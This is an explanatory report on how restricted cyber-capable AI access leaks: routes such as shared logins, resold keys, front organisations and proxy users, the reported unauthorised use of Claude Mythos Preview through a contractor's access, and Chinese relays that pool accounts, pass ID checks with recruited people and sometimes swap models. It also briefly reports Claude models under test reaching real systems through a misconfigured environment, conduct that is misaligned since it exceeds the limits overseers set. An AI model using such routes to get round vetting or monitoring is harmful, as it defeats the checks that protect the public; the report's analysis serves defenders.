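# Account sharing, resale and proxy use of vetted AI access

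## What vetted AI access is and how it can pass to other people

Vetted access is permission to use a restricted AI model, or one with reduced safeguards, that a developer grants after checking who the user is and what they will use it for. Developers often call it trusted access, and a person or organisation that passes the check is an approved user. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began releasing their most capable hacking models this way. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the approach as selective access, which lets a lab sell such a model and still control who uses it. Account sharing, resale and proxy use extend an approved user's access to people the developer never checked.

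Most of the documented trade in AI accounts involves ordinary paid access, which requires no such vetting, so it applies to vetted access only by analogy. The programmes described below do require vetting, but most of what outsiders know about how they work comes from the companies that run them.

### Why developers relax safeguards for some users

Cybersecurity is dual use because the skill that lets a security team find and fix a software flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. The models that Anthropic sells to everyone therefore block most cyber work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The blocking is done mostly by classifiers, separate programs that scan requests for dangerous content. They also block a good deal of legitimate work. By August 2026, many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to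 Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

A security researcher who publishes as AppSec Santa (2026) described being refused while analysing a variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm that had hijacked a software package from the password manager Bitwarden. The worm searched victims' machines for the login tokens of AI coding assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Code. When the researcher asked Claude Code to explain how the worm stole the tokens, it returned a policy block with a link to Anthropic's vetting programme. The researcher applied at noon, naming the practice and citing published work on the worm, and was approved by 3:27 that afternoon. Claude Code then gave a full technical answer to the same question, worded the same way. The only change was the status that Anthropic attached to the researcher's organisation ID.

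This is one person's account, with the question reconstructed from memory, but the researcher's explanation for the block is sound. A request to explain step by step how a token is stolen reads the same whether the person asking wants to detect the attack or copy it, so the developer has to look at who is asking.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access in a demonstration. The default GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a piece of web software. GPT-5.5 with vetted access wrote one but declined to try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, built the live test as well. Vetted access therefore comes in grades, and how much a leak matters depends on which grade leaked.

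### The programmes in late 2026

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most security teams, for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and gives exclusive access to specialised models, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Blue users get the general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards, which OpenAI relaxes only for Red users. Applicants supply identification and describe their professional use, but OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

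Anthropic began by limiting who could use a model. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to give defenders time to fix flaws before comparable models became generally available or reached malicious actors. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. It also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which at first only reduced the safeguards on its less restricted Opus and Sonnet models.

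In October 2026 Anthropic merged the two into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, sets them out:

- Defense Access, for security teams and individual researchers, with no default limit on users
- Red Team Access, for organisations that test systems by attacking them, with up to 75 users
- Specialized Access, for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users and a review in collaboration with the US government

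Glasswing's members move to the last of these. A separate programme covers the life sciences.

Approved users largely get a model that refuses fewer requests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the vetted model and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive. It also trained the successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to be more capable, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. These models stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud provider, but an outsider can use them through an account with access, without stealing the model itself.

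### From the person to the model

When a tester at an approved firm asks a vetted model to examine a piece of malware, her software sends the question with a credential, which is whatever a system accepts as proof that a request comes from an approved user. Passwords, API keys and session tokens are all credentials. An API key is a secret string that lets software send requests to a model, billed to one account. A session token is a string that the server issues after login to keep the user signed in, and it works for anyone who copies it unless the server ties it to a device.

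The server looks up the account that the credential belongs to, and the project, workspace or user role within that account. It then checks whether the vetted programme is enabled for that project or role, and at which tier. This determines which models the request may reach and which blocks apply. The model receives the question only after these checks. The tester is not involved after the first step, and the server relies on her credential instead.

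OpenAI advises customers whose requests to GPT-6 Cyber fail to have an administrator confirm that Daybreak Red is on for the project, that the request carries that project's API key, and that it comes from a network address on the customer's approved list. This suggests that the server checks the account, the key and the network. The address list makes it harder for a stranger to use a leaked key, but it doesn't stop a colleague in the same office from using it.

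An individual who applies to Anthropic must show a government photo ID, describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, along with details of the person applying on its behalf. After approval, the organisation's own administrators decide who gets access. On a Team plan, Anthropic's package for smaller groups, every user gets access automatically. On the two higher tiers, administrators may add only members of the team named in the application, and each administrator takes up one of the limited places.

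An organisation's access has two gaps, one between the organisation the developer checks and the people the organisation picks, and another between those people and the credential that represents them on every request. Most of these people may never have had any contact with the developer.

### Four routes through the gap

Access can pass to an unapproved person at any of these points. The table lists the four routes and adds theft for comparison. The routes follow from how the programmes work, and the table does not show how often each one occurs.

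| Route | What changes hands | Who knows | Check it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login | A password, a session token or a signed-in computer | The approved user and the borrower | The login, which accepts a real credential from the wrong person |
| Resold key | An API key, or the use of one, for money | The seller; the buyer may not know whose account it is | The key check, and the administrator's choice of users |
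| Front organisation | Nothing after approval, since the real user controls the account from the start | The people behind the front | The vetting itself |
| Proxy user | Questions and answers, but no credential | The approved user and usually the person who asks | The limits on purpose and on whom the work is for |
| Theft | A copied credential | At first, only the thief | The login or key check |

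Sharing a login is often the least sinister way to pass on access, as when someone facing a deadline borrows a colleague's account. Whether it matters depends on the tier. On an Anthropic Team plan, the borrower already has the same access and gains nothing. In a Red Team workspace, sharing a login gives someone outside the named team access to a model with far fewer blocks.

Resale can reach many more people, including strangers, because software can use a single API key to serve all of them with no human present. Some may never see the key because they pay for a relay, a service that forwards customers' requests to a model through accounts the customers do not hold. Anthropic has been phasing out this form of credential. Keys for Defense Access on its own developer platform must expire within seven days and will stop working altogether after December 15, 2026, and workspaces in the higher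 tiers already have to switch keys off. A short expiry makes a copied key less valuable, but it does less to stop an approved user who can issue another.

A front organisation applies for access in its own name while the real user is someone else. Every later check works as designed, because the credential does belong to the party that the developer approved. The falsehood is in the application, so better login security will not reveal it. Evidence that the developer can confirm independently, such as a public registry entry, might reveal it, and Anthropic asks for this kind of evidence. An earlier October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed two reasons for turning an organisation away: the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, and the question of whom the work is ultimately for. The depth of such reviews varies a lot. Anthropic aims to decide on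 Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks. A quick decision is not necessarily careless, but it leaves less time to investigate who is behind a plausible company.

A proxy user is an approved user who runs requests for someone who is not approved, without handing over any credentials. This is probably the hardest route to detect from outside, because the approved user is at the keyboard, using their own login, device and network address.

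Both developers permit a supervised version of proxy use, which blurs the boundary. Under what Anthropic calls a managed service, an approved firm's staff run the model for a customer, who receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The customer never writes a prompt or sees the raw output, and Anthropic approves each service separately. OpenAI has a similar scheme for security companies, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) stresses that access to the model stays with the partner. Anthropic reasons that the risk is greatest when a malicious user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the customer receives only a patch or a security alert. A proxy user who enters an outsider's prompts and sends back the raw output gives that outsider the direct control these schemes withhold. Both companies forbid customer work outside the approved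 arrangements.

The routes can also combine. A front organisation might obtain an account and then sell access to it, in which case the vetting failed first and then the key check failed.

Theft also works because the server accepts the credential from anyone who presents it, but here the approved user is a victim. A stolen key and a sold one may look identical in the developer's logs for some time, but a victim, unlike a seller, has every reason to cancel the key and help the investigation. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that hardware security keys make accounts harder to compromise and resell. These keys offer less protection against an approved user who willingly logs in for someone else. Contracts bind an approved user who shares access, but they do not bind a thief.

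### What to ask of any case

The first question about any case is whether the access was vetted, because much of the evidence concerns accounts that were not. The April 2026 incident over a contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview concerns vetted access directly. A marketplace for ordinary subscriptions is indirect evidence, but it can show how sellers divide up an account or how buyers find sellers. The comparison is good for these mechanics, since a key works for whoever holds it, whether or not the account was vetted. It is less reliable for prices and volumes, because vetted accounts are scarcer and AI developers have more reason to watch them.

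It also matters who passed the access on, and whether they meant to. "Unauthorised access" can mean theft, a favour to a colleague or commercial resale, and each calls for a different response.

Known cases are probably skewed towards those that are easy to notice, which limits how far anyone can generalise from them. A stolen key may run up an unusually large bill, and a reseller has to advertise, but a proxy user who asks a few questions a week for a friend does neither. Vetted programmes have an advantage here because Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. A record of the requests therefore usually exists, even if it cannot show who was really asking.

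Finally, the harm from a leak should be judged against what the outsider could have done without it. Anyone can use Anthropic's general models to review code or look for flaws in their own software, and even the vetted tiers prohibit extortion and the mass destruction of data. The damage therefore comes from anything the outsider did that the general models would have refused but the vetted tiers don't prohibit. TechTarget reported that Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share warnings about security threats, has cautioned that widening access to Mythos too soon could lead to leaks. That is a forecast, and a leak does not necessarily lead to an attack. Even when it is clear that an unapproved person reached a vetted model, it may not be clear whether they used it for anything the public version would have refused.

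## Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor's access, April 2026

In April 2026 a small group of AI enthusiasts reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic had released the model only to members of Project Glasswing, but the group reportedly got in through a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, not through one of Glasswing's customers. Most of the public information comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg and who was also the worker whose access the group used.

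### From the announcement to the news report

The dates below combine the source's account with what Anthropic and the press published at the time.

- Before 7 April: Hackers took data from Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models. The data reportedly revealed the format Anthropic uses for its models' online locations. The existence of Mythos was already public, because a security lapse had exposed details of it in an open database.
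- 7 April: Anthropic announced the model and Glasswing, and issued Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its assessment of the model's own risks. The first recipients were a dozen launch partners and around 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model on launch* (2026). The source said the group got in that same day.
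- 8 to 20 April: The group used the model regularly, by the source's account, for tasks such as building simple websites.
- 21 April: Bloomberg published its report at 9:41 p.m. UTC. Anthropic said it was investigating.
- 22 April: Anthropic gave the same statement to other outlets, among them the payments news site behind PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.
- 23 April: The group still had access, wrote Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, citing Bloomberg.

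The claim that access began on launch day comes from the source. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* notes that Anthropic had not said when the access took place. The date is plausible because outside evaluators often test a model before its release, so a contractor's systems could have been connected to Mythos before Glasswing was announced.

### A worker's access and a guess

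Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes at length from the Bloomberg report, whose source said the group relied on the worker's permissions and on knowing the model's location. The worker had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company for which the worker had done contract work. The group belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members look for information about unreleased models and run bots that search sites such as GitHub for details developers have left exposed. The group used the format they knew from the Mercor data to make an educated guess at where Mythos was.

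A correct guess should not have been enough, because the server should still refuse a credential that does not cover the particular model.

If the source's account is accurate, there are probably two possible explanations. The worker's permission may have covered any model the contractor's connection could reach, because nobody had narrowed it. Or the worker's job included Mythos, and the guess only told them where to find a model they already had permission to use. Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, who was commenting from outside the investigation, took the first view in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*. He said the users had reportedly needed only to change a model name. The source also claimed that the group could use a number of other unreleased Anthropic models. That would fit an overly broad permission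 too, but the claim comes only from the same person.

### What Anthropic confirmed

An Anthropic spokesperson told several outlets that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a third-party vendor environment. The statement did not confirm that the access had occurred.

Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. The investigation was at a very early stage, so Anthropic may not have found any yet. Even if its systems were unaffected, the group could have used the model, because people with a contractor's working access don't need to break into Anthropic to do so. Techopedia's unnamed sources said the activity took place on an external development platform, separate from the production API that serves paying customers' software.

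The evidence for everything else is what the source told and showed the reporters. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who feared reprisal, and documentation that the reporters viewed. The person supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

The demonstration is the strongest of these, and is good evidence that the source could use Mythos, or something the reporters accepted as Mythos, at the time. It can't show when the access began or what the group had asked during the previous two weeks. It may not show that anyone else in the group had access, since the source was the contractor's worker and could have given the demonstration alone. Screenshots might fill some of these gaps, but they are easier to fake than a live session.

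The claim that the group avoided cybersecurity work calls for similar caution. The source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc, but also that it chose harmless tasks to avoid detection by Anthropic. The group could have dropped that tactic at any time. A source afraid of reprisal also had good reason to make the use sound innocent.

If the claim is true, the group got very little from Mythos that a public model would have refused to provide, since any general model will build a simple website. The Next Web objected that intent is not a reliable safeguard when a model can produce working exploits by itself. That is a fair point about the risk, because the same access would have worked for someone who wanted exploits, but it doesn't show that anyone in this group produced one.

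### Whose account it was

News reports disagree about whose accounts the group used and how the access spread. Three of them go further than the passages Slashdot quotes:

- SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says the users got in through the credentials of a forum member who works for an evaluation contractor.
- Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that unauthorised users exploited the shared accounts and API keys of vendors with access for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.
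- Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the worker got into the model first and then opened it to colleagues.

The differences affect the remedy. The last column of the table is an inference from each version, not something the outlets reported.

| Version | Whose access | How others got it | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
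| Bloomberg, as quoted by Slashdot | The source's own, from evaluation work | Not explained in the quoted passages | Limiting the worker to assigned models, if Mythos was not one of them |
| SiliconANGLE | A forum member's, as a contractor's worker | The group used the member's credentials | The same limit, or a credential tied to the member's device |
| Hackread | Shared accounts and API keys of several vendors | Unauthorised users exploited them | A separate account for each person, and keys that expire quickly |
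| Tom's Hardware | A contractor's worker | The worker let colleagues in | The same limit, or a check on who was using the worker's access |

Bloomberg's version, as Slashdot quotes it, deserves the most weight because it is closest to the only witness. SiliconANGLE's version is similar, but "credentials" is more specific than the "access" in the quoted passages. The worker might have handed over a login, or might have typed in the others' requests without sharing a credential. Hackread credits Bloomberg for its version, which includes shared accounts and penetration testing, but the passages on Slashdot mention neither. Without a second source, it is best to treat Hackread's version as unconfirmed. The "colleagues" in Tom's Hardware could be co-workers or fellow members of the Discord channel. If they were co-workers, the case would partly be one of sharing among an organisation's own staff.

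The reports also differ slightly on the worker's status. Hackread and The Next Web describe someone currently employed by the contractor, while the passages on Slashdot refer to contract work the person has performed, which could mean the job had ended. If it had, somebody should have closed the account then.

### Why contractors have access at all

AI developers need outsiders to test their models, and testing must start before a release to influence it. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, cites the Financial Review's observation that AI labs commonly use contractors for this. According to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic works with a small number of vendors that help develop its models.

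Contractors can therefore reach a restricted model without going through the programme that vets its customers. They may get access earlier, and sometimes the model they get has reduced safeguards. Anthropic gives such models to evaluators of cyber capabilities and some early partners, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It does so because capability tests are inaccurate if a classifier blocks the model's answers. It is not public whether the contractor in April did this kind of testing, so it is unclear how much hacking help Mythos would have given the group.

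A contractor can leak information as well as access. According to the source, the clue to the location was a naming format exposed in the breach at Mercor, which works with several leading developers. Companies do not normally protect a naming format as they would a password, and this one was useful to the group only because one member already had a working account.

The term "vendor environment" does not specify who ran the system. AFP described a computer system reserved for Anthropic's external vendors, which sounds like something Anthropic provided, while Techopedia's "external development platform" sounds like someone else's. Who ran it affects who could have stopped the group. If the contractor sent all its staff's requests to Anthropic with one company key, Anthropic could identify the contractor but not the individual, and only the contractor could tell an assigned tester from a curious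 employee. Anthropic could still have decided which models that key could access.

### What Anthropic published afterwards

Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons. No later finding by Anthropic has come to light on how many people used the model, how long they had it, which vendor was involved or what changed as a result. Such findings would naturally appear in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Their absence from news coverage therefore does not establish that Anthropic published none.

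Anthropic's security post of 31 August gives information about contractors but does not mention the April access. It responded to other incidents, including three that Anthropic reported on 30 July. In those three, Claude models under test got into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured a third party's test environment and left it connected to the internet. Another incident happened during testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

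Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should by default run tests in a sealed environment with no internet access, and check that it is sealed before each evaluation. They should keep API keys outside that environment, and a monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds. These practices are meant to contain the model, though keeping keys outside the test environment might also make them harder for a person to copy. None of the practices requires a contractor to confirm which of its staff is using the model.

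The same post describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April, around the time the group reportedly got in. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It also required internal services to verify each other's identity and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic attributes the effort to the growth of its own AI agents and the likelihood that well-resourced attackers would want Mythos, rather than to the incident. It concedes that the effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

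### Vetting, access control or monitoring

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made it more likely that the model would reach someone who shouldn't have it.

Suppose that 2,000 people have access and that each, independently, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on during a year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 86% (1 − 0.999^2000). If better vetting halved each person's risk, the chance of a leak would still be about 63%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how little a developer can rely on vetting alone once a programme is large.

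Lindner's argument explains this incident less well, because he was talking about staff at Glasswing companies and the reported leak came from an evaluation contractor. To prevent it by vetting, Anthropic or the contractor would have had to learn that a worker belonged to a private channel that collects unreleased models, and then decide that this was disqualifying. An interviewer could ask about such a hobby, but it wouldn't appear in criminal records or a company register. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had in effect set a challenge, like a hacking contest with access to Mythos as the prize. If he is right, the announcement may have given some people a motive they didn't have when they were hired.

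Access control would have relied less on anyone's judgement. Each contractor's account would have had a list of assigned models, and the server would have blocked the rest. Security people call this least privilege. If Mythos had not been on the worker's list, a correct guess would not have given them access. Summer Fowler, quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), recommends separating vendors tightly from other systems, using short-lived credentials, and logging which model someone accessed and why. Short-lived credentials would have helped mainly if the contract had already ended.

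The source's account best supports a failure of access control, since the group had to guess at a location that nobody had given it. That suggests, but does not prove, that Mythos was not part of the worker's assignment. If the worker was assigned to test Mythos, a list of permitted models would not have prevented the access, and the failure was that a trusted person let others in.

Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio Technologies, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had failed at its weakest link. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that one route outside the customer programme was open. He also recommended, in comments to Hackread, placing decoys inside the system that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. His company sells deception technology, so he has a commercial interest in the recommendation, but the idea suits this case. People who guess at locations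 may guess wrong first, and a decoy at a plausible wrong location would catch them, because no legitimate tester would behave that way.

The way the story came out suggests that monitoring may have failed. A participant told a journalist that the group had been using the model for two weeks. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the access from the press. But it might well have issued the same statement if it had already known and been watching quietly. Whatever Anthropic knew, it had not yet shut the account if Quiroz-Gutierrez is right that the group still had access when Bloomberg reported the story.

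The outsiders' discovery shows that monitoring did not stop the access in time, but it does not show that every part of the monitoring failed. A system that looks for hacking requests would not normally flag someone building a website, and the group reportedly chose its tasks with that in mind. Catching the group would have required checking who was using the model. The simplest way was to compare the models each contractor account used with the models assigned to its holder, if someone had kept a record of the assignments.

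Anthropic's August post gives some reason to think that nobody was watching closely. Anthropic wrote that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. If the contractor's requests were handled the same way, a few harmless sessions would probably have escaped the sample, and would have looked innocent if they hadn't. Such gaps can last for months. According to rud.is, the August Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

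Some commentators argued that foreign governments must have Mythos too. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get the model, China already had. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) asked why anyone should assume that the Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence services did not. Neither offered evidence. A government using the same route would have needed an insider, as the hobbyists did, although intelligence services are practised at recruiting them. The argument is strongest on detection, because this group was caught when one of its members talked to a reporter. A spy making similarly routine requests through a contractor's account would not have talked to one.

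## Chinese relay services that pool and resell accounts

Chinese programmers buy access to Claude and ChatGPT from relays because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China. The relays, which Chinese developers call transfer stations (中转站), run servers outside China and use accounts registered abroad. By contrast, the group that reached Claude Mythos Preview relied on one worker's access, and there is no sign that anyone paid for it.

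These relay services pool and resell ordinary accounts rather than vetted ones, but the market shows in detail how strangers come to share AI accounts on a large scale.

### An open trade

Six of about 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell access to Claude and other American models, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Ahn Kwang-seop (안광섭) writes in a ZDNet Korea column, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (2026), that the same report put the number of sellers in China at thousands to tens of thousands. This estimate is probably a rough guess, given how wide the range is.

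*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) reports that resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, and take yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Customers don't need a foreign bank card or a VPN.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab gave the best account of the market in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026, drawing on public listings, developers' discussions and informal conversations. She found that the buyers include students, professors, hobbyists, tech workers, companies and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

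Anthropic has tried to keep them out by requiring a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. Since September 2025 it has also barred any company more than half owned by firms based in China, wherever the company operates. In April 2026 it began asking some ordinary users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Osawa reports in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that the co-founder of a Beijing startup lost access to Claude Code after that change was announced, although he wasn't sure why. The trade continued, and Qian argues that each new control has created work for people who sell ways around it.

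### From account merchants to customers

Matt Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, divides the market into four layers: merchants who supply accounts and payment cards, account pools, relays, and buyers.

The merchants open accounts in bulk and sell virtual cards that pass American and European billing checks. Other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers, or study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. Some get past identity checks with forged documents or deepfakes. Others use people whom agents recruit in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete the check in person, according to Qian. She compares this to the black market around Worldcoin, a project that verifies people by scanning their irises, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. Software that looks for fakes will not catch these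 people, because their faces and documents are genuine.

An account pool combines dozens or hundreds of these accounts. Its operator tracks each account's remaining usage and moves traffic to other accounts when a developer blocks one. The pool looks like a single service to the relay that buys from it. Lenhard found that pools also hold accounts for coding products built on the big developers' models, so a company that includes Claude in its own product can also become a source of supply.

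Customers deal with the relay, which sells credit, meters use, sends invoices and runs support groups on WeChat. Most relays use free gateway software that many companies also use legitimately to share their own accounts among staff. Finding this software on a server therefore does not show that anyone is reselling access.

Many operators run both a pool and a relay, but almost none run the whole chain. If Anthropic shuts down a relay, the pool that supplied it can sell to another relay, and the customers can switch. Replacing blocked accounts is a separate business, and Ahn reports that suppliers do it within 24 hours.

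### What the developer sees

Suppose a relay has 300 customers and a pool of 100 accounts, and sends each request to whichever account has unused allowance. Anthropic sees 100 account holders, each with a name, a payment card and a network address outside China, but not the 300 customers. In one afternoon, a single account might carry a question about a payment system, part of a physics thesis and the code for a mobile game, each from a different customer.

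Work on dozens of unrelated projects at all hours suggests that an account is pooled, since few programmers work that way. This pattern is stronger evidence of pooling on a personal subscription than on a business account, because a legitimate company may use one API key to serve thousands of its own customers.

Pooling also spreads each customer's requests across many accounts. If Anthropic bans one of the 100 accounts, the relay loses 1% of its capacity and perhaps no customers. Misuse also becomes harder to recognise. Anthropic's Clio tool looks for patterns across accounts, and it once found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. Qian argues that such tools would be worse at detecting someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spreads them over several accounts. A pool spreads requests across accounts even for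 customers who aren't trying to avoid detection.

She also points out that a terrorist could use the same methods as a programmer whom Anthropic has blocked. A relay would hide the terrorist's identity too, but it does not remove the model's safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers still scan every request that reaches Claude, and an ordinary account is subject to the ordinary blocks no matter who uses it.

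### How cheap the access is

Lenhard found a package priced at 425 yuan that offered $3,333 worth of use at Anthropic's list prices. At 6.73 yuan to the dollar, the package costs about $63, or about 1.9 cents per dollar of use, a discount of about 98%.

His post mistakenly gives the rate as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which would make the relay nearly eight times as expensive as Anthropic. In fact, 0.13 is the price in yuan of a dollar's worth of use (425 divided by 3,333). The corrected rate is much closer to those in his own ranking, where the ten cheapest of 49 relays have median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8%.

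Lenhard's post appeared on the site of Vectoral, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, and some of his evidence is weak. He quotes claims from a Chinese forum that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) is a multi-billion-yuan industry and that big players earn hundreds of thousands a day, but all the forum posts he quotes are by the same anonymous user. The prices he reports are more trustworthy, because sellers publish them and Qian's independent research also found very large discounts.

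| Source of the price | Cost of $1 of list-price use | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Qian, usual price of 1 yuan | 15 cents | 85% |
| Qian, lowest price mentioned | 5 cents | 95% |
| Lenhard, medians of the ten cheapest relays | 2.2 to 5.9 cents | 94.1% to 97.8% |
| Lenhard, sample package | 1.9 cents | 98% |

The sample package is therefore at the extreme end, and Qian's usual price is probably a better guide to what an ordinary customer pays.

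These discounts also depend on the relay counting tokens honestly. Developers charge by the token, a small piece of text, so a relay that bills for two tokens when the customer used one doubles its price. Some overcounting is innocent, because Anthropic charges much less for Claude to reread text it has recently processed for the same account. A customer whose requests move between accounts loses that saving. Qian notes that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from deliberate padding.

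### Where the cheap supply comes from

Qian lists several sources that do not require a stolen card, most of which she had described a year earlier in ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China*. Simple arithmetic shows which of these sources could support the prices above.

Anthropic gives new API accounts $5 of free credit. A seller would need 667 of these accounts to supply the $3,333 package, and each would bring in less than ten cents. That has to cover a phone number and the work of registering the account, so sellers probably can't offer the lowest price using free credit alone. At Qian's usual price, a $5 credit brings in about 74 cents, which is more realistic for someone who registers accounts in bulk.

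Relay services also resell access from flat-rate subscriptions. Anthropic's largest Max plan costs $200 a month, and heavy users get far more from it than $200 would buy at API prices. Sellers divide one plan among many customers, sometimes dozens, and give each an hourly quota. A seller charging 15 cents per dollar of list-price use would have to get about $1,350 of use out of the plan each month to break even, and one charging 1.9 cents would need more than $10,500.

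Sellers also buy other people's unused quota or obtain corporate and educational discounts. These could lower their costs, but a 98% discount would require someone to give the access away almost for free.

Fraud can bring operators' costs close to zero. They open accounts with stolen cards, or use the service and then have the card company reverse the charge. Lenhard adds that some operators send their customers' requests through a company's public support chatbot, so the company pays for them. Qian could not establish how much of the supply depends on stolen cards.

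An operator can also sell access below cost and make up the loss in other ways. Chinese developers call this "one fish, three meals" (一鱼三吃), because the operator makes money from selling access, from cheating customers on the model they get or the amount they are billed, and from their data.

### Whether customers get the model they pay for

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of model substitution in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They studied "shadow APIs", their term for services that resell access to models in restricted regions without disclosing its source. They looked for these services in code published with papers from two 2024 AI conferences, then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services. They found 17 services, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Fifteen of the services were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves.

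The team tested three of the more popular services between September and December 2025. On each, they bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and compared the answers with those from the developers' own services. They also fingerprinted the models by asking them a set of chosen questions and comparing their answers with those of known models.

In 11 of the 24 cases, the fingerprint matched a model other than the one advertised. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open Chinese model. The method was right 96% of the time when the team tested it on endpoints whose true model they knew.

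Some of the eleven mismatches do not look like cheating. Four matched a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which probably would not save the service money. The GLM-4-9B result is also puzzling, because the supposed GPT-5 on those two services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, and such a small model should have done much worse. The evidence is strongest where the fingerprint and the test scores agree. For example, one service's DeepSeek-Reasoner matched a version that does not reason at length, and it scored 39 points lower than the real model on the same mathematics test.

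In the most widely quoted result, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly on MedQA, a medical exam, through Google's own service but only about 37% through the three resellers. Qian and Ahn both give this as an example of swapped models, but the fingerprints on all three services matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money, which would still cheat the customer but isn't substitution. Qian and Ahn also describe the study as an audit of 17 services, but the team tested only three.

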